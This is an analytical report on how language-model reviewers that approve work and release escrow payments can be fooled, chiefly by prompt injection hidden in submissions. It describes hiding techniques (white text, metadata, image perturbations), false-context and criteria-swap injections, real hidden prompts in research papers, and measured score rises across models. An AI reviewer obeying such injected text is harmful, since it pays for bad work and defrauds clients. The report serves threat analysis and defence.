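# Manipulating AI reviewers that approve work and release payment

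## What AI reviewers do and who would want to manipulate them

An AI reviewer is a language model that judges whether submitted work meets the requirements that a buyer and a seller agreed on. Some marketplaces and payment systems release payment based on that judgement. Suppose a client offers 500 dollars for a report on twenty suppliers of industrial pumps, with a price for each supplier and a source for each price. The client deposits the money, a worker uploads the report, a language model compares it with the requirements and returns "pass", and software sends the 500 dollars to the worker. Quite possibly, no one on the client's side has opened the file.

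The client in such a job may be a person, a company or a software agent, and so may the worker. Both sides agree on the acceptance criteria (twenty suppliers, twenty prices, twenty sources) before the work starts. The deposit sits in escrow, held by a third party or a program until a stated condition is met. Settlement pays the held money to the worker or returns it to the client. The submission is everything the worker hands in for review: files, text, code, images, links and the covering note. Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for jobs of this kind, uses "provider" for the worker and "evaluator" for the reviewer. A reviewer makes a false approval by accepting work that does not meet the criteria, and a false rejection by refusing work that does.

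The system's operator uses a language model for this job because ordinary software can do only part of it. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for trade between AI agents, divides tasks into objective ones, whose result a program can check against a fixed rule, and subjective ones, which need judgement. Sorting a list is objective because a program can check that the output is in order and contains exactly the elements of the input. The pump report has both objective and subjective parts. A program can count twenty rows, but it cannot easily check whether a cited page supports the price next to it, or whether the text is useful to a buyer. So the operator puts the criteria and the submission into a prompt and asks the model for a verdict in a fixed format.

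The weakness comes from that same prompt, which gives the model the operator's instructions and the worker's material as one run of text, with no hard boundary between them. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The term "crafted submission" is broader and covers any submission designed to change the verdict by something other than the quality of the work. Thin content with confident formatting can qualify even if it contains no instructions.

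### Three degrees of authority

How much harm a wrong verdict does depends on what the verdict sets in motion.

An advising reviewer gives scores and reasons to a person who decides. At Topcoder, a large platform for coding contests, experienced human reviewers normally make the final decisions and use the AI output as guidance, according to the company's *AI Reviewers*. However, under the rules in its *AI Reviewers Member Help Guide*, a submission that fails the AI check does not reach the human reviewers unless someone unlocks it. Entrants can appeal a fail from a human reviewer but not one from the AI. Human reviewers therefore see work that the AI wrongly approves, but may never see work that it wrongly rejects.

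A deciding reviewer gives a final verdict, and separate software acts on it. That software typically reads a single pass-or-fail field and sends a fixed sum to a fixed recipient if the work passes. Nothing the model writes can change the sum or the recipient, so a crafted submission can at most cause a wrong verdict on that one job.

A paying reviewer issues the payment command itself by calling a tool. Depending on the limits the operator has set, text in a submission could then affect whether the reviewer pays, how much it pays, and whom it pays.

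Others use different categories. Chandler Fang, founder of the startup T54 Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agent transactions come in two fundamental types, those with a human in the loop and those agents carry out autonomously. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, uses four levels that run from pure advice to full autonomy. Both scales mainly track how often a person steps in. That matters a lot, but the scales place deciding and paying reviewers close together, even though a manipulated paying reviewer can do much more damage.

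### Which systems exist

Some AI reviewers approve work and release payment with no human involved, but these are mostly samples, prototypes and small services. Established platforms tend to keep a person available to intervene.

The closest match to the 500-dollar job is sample code from Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC. Circle's *How to Build a Payments App with Instant, Low-Cost Payouts* (2025) describes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, that holds the client's deposit. Two functions move money out, one to pay the worker and one to refund the client, and only a wallet labelled "agent" can call them. When an AI model finds that the work meets the written agreement, the application calls the payout function from that wallet. The contract already stores the recipient and the amount, so the model is a deciding reviewer in the sense above, although Circle describes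 this as an AI agent triggering the payment. The developer documentation for Arc, Circle's own blockchain, lists a similar sample in which a freelancer and a client agree on criteria, a deadline and an amount, an OpenAI vision model evaluates the uploaded work, and the contract pays the freelancer or refunds the client. The listed steps include no human check between upload and settlement.

In a 2025 conference talk, covered in AI Engineer's *Automating Escrow with USDC and AI*, Circle's developer-relations lead, Corey Cooper, demonstrated a job on a test network that paid ten dollars for a marketing image of a fictitious brand. A person approved the terms that a model had extracted from the agreement, but a score from the image check decided the payout. Cooper did not give the pass mark or any measure of accuracy. He told the audience not to deploy the sample in production as it stood and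 recommended that a payments professional remain the final approver. At the time, Circle had not released a production system that judged work and paid for it.

AgentTrust goes further, according to its developer, Ed White (eamwhite1). His *Why AI Agents Can't Be Trusted With Money* describes an escrow service for jobs between AI agents on the XRP Ledger, a public blockchain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task description and the submitted work, then returns PASS or FAIL with a score from 0 to 100 and a list of criteria met and missed. If the work passes, the service's own wallet releases the escrow. If it fails, the money stays locked and the worker gets detailed feedback and can try again. The client can reclaim the deposit after the deadline. No person takes part in the decision. White says the service is live and handles real money, but he doesn't say how many jobs or how much money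 it has handled, so his account is better evidence that one developer can build such a service than that many people use it.

Topcoder supplies the best evidence from an established platform. For simple contests, it offers a mode without human reviewers. According to Topcoder's guide, AI reviewers score the entries during a 24-hour phase, and the "copilot", the person who manages the contest, then has 12 hours to change the scores. If the copilot changes nothing, the platform automatically announces the winners based on the AI scores. The guide does not connect this announcement to a transfer of prize money.

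AI reviewers that release payment can be found where AI agents hire people. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents book people for errands and photographs, and according to HCAMag's *AI's latest side hustle*, an agent can check that a task is complete before releasing payment. The platform has claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, a figure JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) repeats, but sign-ups are a poor measure of how much work is reviewed and paid for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected all 303 listings visible on one day that February. Of these, 99 were posted through interfaces meant for software, which does not prove that an AI acted alone. Only 37 counted as completed, and 35 of those recorded no filled position. Models may have released very few payments there on their own judgement.

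Related systems automate approval and payment to different degrees. ETHGlobal's *Hands for AI* is a hackathon project in which an agent posts tasks, evaluates the submissions and releases the money with no human operator. Freehand, whose software audits invoices, has announced a commercial product that also approves and pays them (IT Business Net, *Freehand Launches Freehand Pay, Expanding AI Teams from Invoice Audit to Payment*, 2026). An invoice, like commissioned work, comes from someone who wants to be paid. Terac's *Reviewing Work* describes a more conservative system, used to recruit people for research studies. Its AI settles only the clear cases when screening applicants, and payment for finished work depends on a person's approval, a completion signal from an outside survey tool or, for some tasks, the participant's own report. In IETF's *VCAP* (2026), an individual's draft protocol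 that has not been adopted as a standard, an independent verifier triggers the escrow and sends ambiguous cases to a human.

### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

The attacker usually controls only the submission. The operator writes the reviewer's instructions, the client and the worker have already agreed on the criteria, and the contract code does not change. Many systems also allow repeated attempts. AgentTrust accepts revised work after a FAIL, and Topcoder's entrants see their AI scores and feedback during a contest and can resubmit as often as they like until it closes. Such feedback is as useful to a dishonest worker looking for what the model overlooks as to an honest one who has missed a requirement. AgentTrust also sells verdicts separately, at 0.1 XRP each, to anyone who sends a task description and a piece of work to its public interface, so a worker could test a submission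 before handing it in.

Attackers probably also know a good deal about how the reviewer works. They know the acceptance criteria, which everyone needs to do the job. Topcoder also publishes the name of its default model, how each type of question converts into points, and the fixed checks that run before the model sees anything. For instance, an entry with fewer than three source files or less than three kilobytes of source raises a critical flag. A sample result on the same page has a pass mark of 75 out of 100. Publishing all this is reasonable, because honest entrants need most of it and someone who can keep resubmitting would probably soon work it out anyway. A sensible threat model assumes that the attacker knows everything except perhaps the exact wording of the prompt.

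The most obvious reason to manipulate an AI reviewer is to get paid. Acceptance can also be useful without payment, for example when it carries a weak entry through to the next round or keeps a client from cancelling a longer contract. A third motive is to build a good record. ERC-8183 recommends that each completed job count as a positive signal for the worker's reputation, so someone could collect false approvals on cheap jobs, with little interest in the fees, in order to win an expensive one later.

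### Three kinds of attacker

The simplest case is a dishonest worker who has done the pump report badly, or has found eleven suppliers and invented nine more, and tailors the submission so that the model approves it anyway.

An outsider can reach the reviewer through an innocent worker's submission. A report may quote web pages, a program may include other people's libraries, and a supplier's brochure may be attached. Any of these can contain text that the worker never noticed. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that anything an agent fetches from a marketplace, including the result of a task, could contain embedded instructions. They treat this kind of manipulation as theoretical and observed no case of it in their 303 listings. The outsider's motive depends on how much authority the reviewer has. An outsider can't profit directly from a deciding reviewer that pays only the named worker, though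 a competitor might want the work rejected. A paying reviewer is a more attractive target because the outsider can hope to redirect the money.

An honest worker may also be blamed for a prompt injection. In Chainlink's *Agent Labor*, a hackathon marketplace that its builders ran in simulation, the model can return three verdicts: approved, not approved and cheated. Prompt injection counts as cheating and lowers the worker's trust score by ten points. The rule doesn't distinguish between a worker who planted the text and one who copied it unknowingly.

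The last attacker is a worker colluding with the reviewer's operator. The operator picks the model, writes the prompt and usually holds the key that releases the money. In Circle's sample contract, whoever controls the agent wallet can pay out without running the model, so the worker doesn't need to craft a submission. Mao and colleagues include collusion against escrow among their twelve routes of attack, but they rank it with the more speculative ones because they lack direct evidence.

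### Deception, bribery and software bugs

These attacks are worth distinguishing mainly because they call for different remedies. The central distinction in Sun and colleagues' threat model is between an evaluator that is deceived and one that cheats. A deceived evaluator is honest, but the other party's language changes its report while the facts about the task stay the same. A cheating evaluator breaks the rules on purpose, alone or with accomplices.

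Bribery appeals to the operator's interests, and the usual remedy is a bond, money that the operator deposits and loses if someone proves misconduct. A software bug can release money wrongly even when every verdict is correct, for example if a contract pays twice or lets a stranger's wallet call the payout function, but a programmer can fix it permanently. Neither remedy prevents someone from deceiving the AI reviewer. Even when the operator is honest and the code does exactly what its specification requires, the escrow can still pay for a report with nine invented suppliers. The payment record is little help afterwards, because it shows a valid approval followed by a valid transfer whether the model judged the work well, was deceived by a crafted submission or was never consulted.

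## How a verdict becomes a payment

Under ERC-8183, the draft Ethereum standard for escrowed jobs from February 2026, a single transaction from the reviewer's account turns a verdict into a payment. The standard specifies a smart contract that holds the client's money and tracks the job's progress. Once the worker has submitted, only the reviewer, which the standard calls the evaluator, can mark the job as completed. The evaluator is one blockchain address, which the client names when creating the job. A person, another contract, or the client may control that address, but in the systems this report covers, it belongs to software that acts on a language model's answer.

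### Six states, three of them final

| State | What it means | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The job exists, but the escrow holds no money yet | The client can fund the job or reject it |
| Funded | The escrow holds the client's money | The worker can submit; the evaluator can reject; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Submitted | The worker has handed in the work | The evaluator can complete or reject; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
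| Completed | The worker has the money | Nobody |
| Rejected | The client has any deposit back | Nobody |
| Expired | The client has the deposit back because the deadline passed | Nobody |

Take the 500-dollar pump report. The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and the addresses of the worker and the evaluator. Either side enters the price, and the client then funds the job, stating the price it expects to pay. The contract must refuse the deposit if the two figures differ, so that a worker can't raise the price at the last moment. (The reference code in the same document leaves this check out.)

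From then on, the client cannot withdraw the money on its own. This protects the worker, who might otherwise finish the report and find the escrow empty. The client also cannot release the money early unless it is the evaluator too, according to a reply in Ethereum's discussion thread for the draft. A client that makes an AI reviewer the evaluator therefore gives up the power to withdraw the money or release it early.

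When the worker submits a report, the reviewer's software detects the submission, fetches the file and has the model judge it. If the report passes, the software calls a function named `complete`. The contract checks that the job is in the Submitted state and that the call comes from the evaluator's address, then pays in the same transaction. With a platform fee of 2 percent and an evaluator fee of 1 percent, the worker would receive 485 dollars of a 500-dollar payment. One developer in the thread estimated that checking a submission with several models takes two to five seconds, so the money could probably move within about a minute of the upload. The reference code pays the evaluator's fee only on completion, so an operator who relies on that fee earns nothing by rejecting bad work.

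If the report fails, the software calls `reject` and all 500 dollars go back to the client. The worker cannot revise the report and resubmit it within the same job. A commenter in the thread objected that a small correction might have been enough, and proposed an optional path from Rejected back to Funded. An advantage of the strict version is that a dishonest worker gets only one attempt per deposit.

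A job can also end without a verdict. In Ethereum's thread, someone who runs a reviewing service warns that jobs stay stuck in Submitted if the evaluator goes offline. After the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund, and the worker gets nothing even if the report was good. Until someone does, the evaluator can still approve the job, as Sun and colleagues confirmed on a local test chain.

A parser between the model and the contract turns the model's text into a function call, and it also affects who gets paid. Sun and colleagues had 14 language models score existing answers to 120 requests, added two voting panels, and sent the resulting 1,920 decisions through an ERC-8183 escrow contract, which followed every verdict it received. A strict parser found no usable verdict in 232 of the decisions, and these ended in a refund at the deadline. A looser parser, applied to the same model outputs,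 found verdicts in 91 of the 232, and 67 of those led to payment. Human raters had scored 40 of the 67 paid answers below the pass mark.

Under the standard, nobody can reverse the payment once `complete` has gone through. Before that, the main way to stop it is a hook, an optional second contract that the client attaches when creating the job. A hook runs before and after most steps and can block them, so a client could use one to impose a waiting period before payment. None of the draft's example hooks does this. The reference code also lets an administrator replace the contract's program, which might allow someone to intervene while the escrow still holds the money, but not after the worker has it.

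### What the official warnings leave out

According to the draft's security notes, the evaluator is trusted once the worker has submitted, and a malicious one "can complete or reject arbitrarily". The draft has no dispute resolution or arbitration. For high-value jobs, the notes recommend reputation or staking (the evaluator puts up a bond).

These warnings concern evaluators who cheat, but an honest evaluator whose model has been fooled sends the same `complete` call from the same address. A bond does not prevent that mistake.

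The standard allows the evaluator to be a contract that runs its own checks, such as verifying a cryptographic proof, which suits objective tasks. One participant in the thread, who had run a similar system since December 2025, reported using an AI coordinator to evaluate research, creative work and analysis. The participant described the evaluator's role as "where the real complexity lives", and the standard leaves that complexity to whoever builds the reviewer.

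### What the contract records

When the worker submits, the contract receives only a 32-byte reference, not the pump report itself. The reference can be any identifier but is typically a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The contract writes the reference to the public log without opening the report. It also stores the job description as text, but the payment code doesn't interpret it.

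The approval contains even less information. It is a call to `complete` with the job number and an optional 32-byte reason, which can be all zeros. An operator can use the reason to publish a hash of the model's full assessment. The hash can later be used to prove that the assessment existed in that form, but not that it was right or that the model read the correct file. Evaluators also have no common format for their attestations. As a participant in Ethereum's thread pointed out, two evaluators can assess the same type of job and leave records that nobody can compare.

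Sun and colleagues formalize this as Proposition 1. Let T be the complete payment record of an approved job, and let Y be 1 if the work meets the criteria and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the system's rules allow two situations with the same T, one with Y = 1 and one with Y = 0. Then nobody can work out from T alone whether the approval was wrong, because any method that uses only T must give the same answer in both situations, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

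Under ERC-8183, two jobs can show the same deposit, submission, approval and transfer even if one worker delivers a list of twenty real suppliers and the other delivers eleven real ones and nine invented ones. Both lists can be submitted under the same reference because the standard does not require the reference to be a hash of the content.

Requiring a hash would only partly solve the problem. It would establish which file the worker delivered, so an auditor with a copy could check it again. But whether the report meets the criteria also depends on facts outside the file, such as whether a supplier exists and what its price list contained that day, and these don't affect the hash. For an objective task such as sorting, the problem goes away if the record includes a proof that the output is correct, an exception Sun and colleagues make explicitly.

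The proposition is useful in practice because it shows which records an operator has to keep. Anyone investigating a suspicious payment later needs the submission, the criteria and the sources as they stood at the time, and the blockchain provides none of these. The proposition is almost trivial mathematically, and it gives no estimate of how often approvals are wrong.

### Missing guarantees and ignored evidence

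A wrong payment can happen because there is no good evidence, which Sun and colleagues call a "hole", or because good evidence exists but isn't used, which they call a "break". In their example, a job pays ten units for sorting a list. There is a hole if no one verifies the output. There is a break if a verifier checks the output and issues a valid receipt, but the escrow pays on any authorised request without looking at the receipt.

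Both problems could affect the pump report. Suppose a link checker finds that nine of the twenty source pages don't exist and writes this to a log. The model passes the report anyway, and the contract pays because it checks only that the call came from the right address. An engineer can fix this by making payment depend on the link checker's result. In tests on ERC-8183 with tasks a program could check, Sun and colleagues found that this kind of repair blocked the payments that shouldn't have been made.

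Now suppose all twenty pages exist, but several don't support the price next to them. No ordinary program can check that reliably, so there is no trustworthy result to base payment on. A stricter contract would not help, because the operator needs a better judgement of the work, which is much harder to get.

Honest workers are also at risk when a single evaluator controls the only route to acceptance, because good work can't be accepted if that evaluator stays silent. This is why Sun and colleagues give ERC-8183 no credit for ensuring that good work can get accepted. They give it partial credit for keeping bad work out, since that depends on the evaluator. None of the twelve systems and standards they assessed earned full credit for either. I would not read too much into the totals, because "partial" covers anything that relies on an extra assumption about trust, time or resources. The ratings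 also measure what a design guarantees, not how often it pays for bad work.

### Signed verdicts and proofs of execution

Under VCAP, the individual IETF draft mentioned earlier, the marketplace holds the money. When the worker delivers, the marketplace sends a request to a verifier, which may be a language model, a browser script, a human or a combination. The verifier returns a message with a true-or-false result, a hash of its evidence and a digital signature. The marketplace releases the money if the result is true and refunds it if the result is false, and both outcomes are final.

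The signature shows which verifier sent the result and that nobody changed it on the way, but a fooled model's verdict gets an equally valid signature. *ADRP* (2026), an IETF draft on disputes by the same author, notes that a valid proof bundle shows that an agent took certain actions, not that those actions satisfied the client. ADRP therefore separates disputes that code can settle using the evidence from disputes about meaning. The latter require acceptance criteria fixed in advance and, where these are missing or vague, an arbitrator.

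If the verifier hasn't replied within a set time, 30 minutes by default, VCAP keeps the money in escrow and requires a human to decide. The draft also lists ambiguity as a reason for human review, but the verifier's message has no field for "unsure". An uncertain model has to return true or false, report an error, or let the time run out. If a crafted submission gets the model to return true, no human will see the case.

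If a worker delivers twice for the same escrow, the marketplace must return the existing result, which prevents repeated attempts at manipulation. But the worker's delivery message can include hints about what to check, such as a web address and a phrase that should appear there. One optional hint, `auto_approve`, skips automated verification and relies on the worker's word. A sensible marketplace would ignore that hint unless the client had agreed to it, but the draft doesn't require this.

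A VCAP payment can therefore be stopped only while the verifier is working, which could take seconds, plus however long a human needs after a timeout. Marketplaces must define an escalation path for contested results, but the escrow cannot be reversed once it is marked "released". Recovering the money would depend on the underlying payment method, which may be a bank transfer, a card processor or a cryptocurrency.

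*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a "verify-then-pay" design, in which the escrow pays only if there is proof that the worker's agent carried out the task. The proof combines a cryptographic record of the agent's exchanges with websites and models, a signed token with hashes of the inputs and outputs, and a certificate from secure hardware about the program that ran. A verification service checks this evidence and publishes a fingerprint of it, which the escrow contract checks before paying. If verification fails or takes too long, the client gets a refund.

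This works best when the client is paying for the action itself. If the job is to buy a particular pair of headphones, a verified receipt from the shop shows most of what the client needs to know. For the pump report, the proof could show that the agent visited twenty websites and produced this exact file, but not that the file's prices match those on the websites or that the report is useful. Goenka and colleagues leave the quality of outputs to future work and suggest using probabilistic models to compare the result with the client's request. That would bring back a reviewer that a crafted submission might fool. Their four attack scenarios include an agent that tries to get paid without a valid proof, but not one that submits a valid proof with bad work.

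TessPay applies stricter checks to larger payments. Payments under 10 dollars may need only a simple receipt, while those from 10 to 1,000 dollars need the full proof, which takes seconds to minutes. Above 1,000 dollars, the design adds more witnesses and a longer wait for blockchain confirmation, and it may add a challenge period in which someone can stop the payment. Goenka and colleagues don't specify how long that period lasts. The 500-dollar report falls in the middle tier, so the client has no time to object once the proof passes.

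### When silence releases the money

Ordinary freelance platforms also release money without anyone judging the work, but only after a waiting period. As of September 2026, Upwork gives the client of a fixed-price contract 14 days to review a submission. The client can approve it, request changes or ask for a refund. If the client requests changes, the 14 days restart when the worker resubmits. If the client asks for a refund, the worker has seven days to answer or dispute the request. If the client does nothing for 14 days, Upwork releases the money, then places it in a security hold for another five days before the worker can withdraw it.

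If the client doesn't respond, the 500 dollars therefore stays on the platform for 19 days. Only the first 14 days are clearly for review, since Upwork describes the five-day hold that follows as protection against fraud and chargebacks (reversals of a card payment by the bank). The client can shorten the wait by paying early, an option listed in Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*.

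Smaller platforms move faster. According to Legiit's *When can I withdraw my earnings after I deliver an order*, an order completes after three days without a response, and the money then stays in escrow for five more. AirGigs' *Why did my order complete without my approval* also gives a three-day period, but the timer stops when the buyer asks for a revision and restarts with the next delivery. Fiverr sellers must wait 14 days after an order is complete before they can use the money, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms.

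A client on Upwork who never opens the file also pays for nine invented suppliers. But a client who opens it on the tenth day can still ask for changes or a refund, whereas under ERC-8183 the money may be transferred within a minute of the upload. A platform could combine the two by having the model's approval start a review period instead of triggering the transfer. Honest workers would then wait longer for their money, even though faster payment is one purpose of automated review.

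The systems also differ in what happens when nobody acts. One commenter in the Ethereum thread argued that payment should go through by default, because disputes ought to be rare in a healthy economy. The freelance platforms work roughly this way, so a dishonest worker can get paid if the client neglects to respond for three days or two weeks. ERC-8183 instead refunds the client by default, so a worker with a bad report has to get the model to explicitly approve it.

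## Instructions hidden in the submission

A worker who has done the pump report badly can address part of the submission to the model instead of the client, hoping the model will follow it as if the operator had written it.

### How the file reaches the model

Reviewing software usually starts by converting the file to plain text. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, built a test version of such a system for scientific papers. Their software used MinerU to convert each PDF to Markdown, a text format that keeps headings and tables. It then put the converted paper into a prompt with the operator's instructions, which gave the model's role, the criteria to apply and the format of the answer. The model returned a score and a reason for each criterion, and the software added up the scores to get a decision.

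Chat models label the two parts differently, usually "system" for the operator's instructions and "user" for the submission, and Sahoo and colleagues followed that practice. But the model processes the instructions, the labels and the submission as a single sequence, and it gives priority to the operator's part only because it was trained to. That training works most of the time. In *LongPIBench*, a set of tests for attacks hidden in long documents, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) identify an underlying limitation, which is that language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from other content in the same prompt.

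Hidden instructions are harder to deal with in reviewing than in a task like translation, because the submission is supposed to influence the verdict. A covering note that explains where to find the sources for rows 12 to 20 helps the reviewer. A note claiming that the client has dropped the requirement for sources looks much the same, and the model can't check it unless the operator also supplies a record of what the client agreed to. If the operator tells the model to ignore everything in the submission that concerns the review, the model would ignore the useful note too.

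In *Important: You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) examined a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as it graded a student's answer. They measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of text contributes to the next step of the computation. When they added an injected instruction, the sentences of the grading rubric lost about five times as much attention as other parts of the prompt, and the injected text received more than the rubric did. This fits the idea that the injection competes with the criteria. But this is a case study of one small model, and attention explains only part of the behaviour. When they added warnings to the prompt, the warning that drew the most attention wasn't the one that best suppressed the injection.

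### What a person sees and what the model reads

A client who opens the pump report sees a page, but the model usually gets whatever text the converter found in the file, which can be quite different. In August 2026, Techdirt quoted a warning from Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, that a tool summarising a legal brief reads the file's full text layer, including white text on a white background that a human reader would miss. The article was prompted by a plaintiff without a lawyer who had hidden instructions in court filings and, when caught, hid more.

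In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 9,774 PDFs with hidden instructions by copying harmless documents and adding text that was white, tiny, low in contrast, outside the visible page or in a drawing mode that leaves no mark. They kept a file only if the text was invisible on the rendered page but appeared when software extracted the contents. Their experiment tested detection of such files, so it doesn't show how often a model would obey the text. Hidden instructions are easy to overlook because conversion to plain text discards position, colour and drawing mode, so neither the model nor a filter that inspects its input can see that the text was hidden.

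Submitters can hide instructions in other formats too. A web page can contain comments that browsers don't display. A font can show one letter on the screen while the file stores another. A document's metadata (title, author, keywords) may enter the prompt even though few readers look at it. A client who runs a program without reading its source code won't see the comments in the code.

The operator could avoid most invisible text by giving the model a picture of each page, but text inside images would still reach the model, including small print in a chart. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, also changed the pixels of scientific figures without adding any words. Against three small open models, changes meant to be imperceptible raised the total score by 9 to 14 points on average, out of a possible 80 across eight scores. The researchers needed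 full access to each model's internals to compute those changes, so a worker facing a commercial model would have to develop the image on a different model and hope it worked on the commercial one too.

How much it matters to hide an instruction depends on who else looks at the file. If a person makes the final decision, as at Topcoder, a visible instruction would probably expose the worker. In an escrow where no person opens the submission, the worker has little need to hide it, at least until someone complains. Hiding matters more to an outsider who wants a worker to copy the text into a report without noticing it.

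### Kinds of injected text

The crudest injections directly command the model to ignore its instructions and give the highest score. They are also the easiest to recognise, because honest work rarely contains such commands.

Other injections supply false context, such as a claim that the review is already over, that someone in authority has approved the work, or that similar submissions received full marks. The model reasons from this false premise to the wrong verdict, so the text does not need to include anything that looks like an order. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between instruction attacks, which take over the verdict with a command, and content attacks, which shift it by manipulating the content and context of the evaluation.

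An attacker can also alter the criteria. Li and colleagues wrote some injections that replaced the grading rubric, and others that substituted a different question or a fake model answer. In the pump report, injected text could present a shorter set of requirements as the agreed one, so that a list of eleven suppliers appears complete.

Any of these can be written in another language, which might get past a filter that looks for English phrases and a client who can't read that language. Sahoo and colleagues also tried disguises such as deliberate misspellings and odd symbols, which change how the text looks but not its purpose.

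### Hidden instructions in research papers

The best-documented use of these methods outside a laboratory is in scientific publishing. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. Most of the instructions were short and asked for a positive review or told the model not to mention weaknesses.

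The authors had a motive because reviewers use language models, with or without permission. Sahoo and colleagues cite an estimate by the detection company Pangram that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Some conferences have also made AI reviews official. AAAI, for example, has launched its own AI review system.

One author, a Waseda professor, defended the hidden text as a countermeasure against "lazy reviewers" who use AI. On this account, the instruction was a trap that could catch only reviewers who broke the rules. The defence has some merit because many conferences forbid reviewers to give papers to a chatbot. But a request for praise is a badly designed trap. If it works, the author gets a good review and nobody learns that the reviewer cheated. An instruction to include an unusual but harmless phrase would expose the reviewer without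 helping the author.

A KAIST author, by contrast, called the hidden text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. ICML's organisers had barred reviewers from using language models to write reviews that year. They still treated a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if it was meant to obtain a favourable review, and held that a reviewer breaking the rules did not excuse the author.

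Zhao and colleagues draw on a survey that documents 18 arXiv papers with confirmed hidden injections. These include simple commands, attempts to change the reviewer's identity, and structured lists that replace the review requirements, so real authors have used at least two of the classes above. *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a paper in November 2026 that contained phrases telling a reviewer to write a positive review. The publisher said the phrases breached its editorial policies. The paper had appeared in a biomechanics journal, and *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) adds that the paper's authors confirmed inserting the text. *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports on prompts for AI reviewers in published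 papers, which suggests that this was not the only case.

These cases show that people with something to gain will try this, even under their own names and with their careers at stake. An anonymous worker on a marketplace risks less. Nobody has shown that a particular hidden sentence changed a particular review, so we need experiments to tell whether the instructions work.

### Which models changed their decisions

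Researchers have mostly tested AI reviewers on scientific papers and student essays, so the results are only indirect evidence about paid deliverables. An essay grader judges general qualities such as clarity and depth, while an escrow reviewer has a list of requirements, some of which a program can check. This should leave less room for manipulation. But the worker knows the requirements in advance, and the reviewer often has to choose between pass and fail, so a small change in its judgment of a borderline submission can release the whole payment.

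Sahoo and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models. They collected 200 documents: 125 papers that ICLR had rejected, 45 that it had accepted, and 30 conference templates with no scientific content. They put one of 15 injections into each document, in white one-point type at the bottom of the last page. Each reviewing model scored the documents on seven criteria from 0 to 5, and a total of 21 or more out of 35 counted as some form of acceptance. Eight open models, run on the researchers' own machines, reviewed all 200 documents. Five commercial models reviewed a subset of 50, to save money.

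For each model, the table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of accepted documents under whichever of the 15 injections worked best on that model.

| Model | Largest rise in acceptances (points) |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | 86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 48 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 38 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 |
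| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 |

Hidden instructions could make all eight open models accept many more papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only commercial model with more than a handful of changed decisions, and its 13-point increase corresponds to about six papers, so the exact figure means little. GPT-5 mini accepted no additional papers, but its scores rose by as much as 1.8 points out of 35. Some of those increases might have changed the decision if the pass mark had been lower or the papers had scored closer to it.

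The table shows the most effective injection for each model, so it overstates what an attacker would achieve with a single guess. Mistral Small's acceptances rose by 86 points under one injection and fell by 12 under another. Appeals to popularity or expert opinion often backfired, and GPT-5 lowered its score by about one point when the hidden text claimed that a workshop had unanimously praised the paper. Tulu 3's acceptances rose by the same 35 points under most of the injections, regardless of their wording, which suggests that the added text disrupted its judgement and that it wasn't following the instructions.

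Size was a poor guide to resistance. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 are of similar size, yet most injections barely changed Qwen 3's acceptance rate, while nine of the 15 raised Gemma 3's by more than 30 points. An operator who wants to run a cheap open model can't infer its resistance from its size or from a related model, and would have to test it directly.

### Tests on essays and exam answers

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton business school, found much more resistance to hidden instructions in newer commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini graded 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers from 0 to 10. Each paper had one version without an injection and six with either a one-sentence command or a long, insistent paragraph at the beginning, middle or end. Every model graded every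 version ten times, for a total of roughly 40,000 gradings.

Across the three newer model families, the injections raised grades by an average of 2.6 percentage points, about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Grades from Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, and neither did those from GPT-5.2, with or without extra reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro raised the longer papers' grades by more than ten percentage points when the long paragraph came at the beginning or in the middle, but not when it came at the end. GPT-4o mini raised its grades by nearly 20 points on average and was most affected when the injection came at the end. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the file therefore can't be sure where to put the text.

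How much such a gain matters depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 75 out of 100, as in Topcoder's sample result, an extra 2.6 points would change the result only for work that had nearly passed, whereas an extra ten would pass work that had scored 65. An average also doesn't show whether every paper gained a little or a few gained a lot, and the second would be worse for an escrow.

The models rarely reported the injections they found. In the newer families, 1.4 percent of gradings mentioned an injection, and for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, 0.1 percent did. A marketplace that relies on the reviewer to report injections would therefore miss most failed attempts, and a dishonest worker could keep trying without being noticed.

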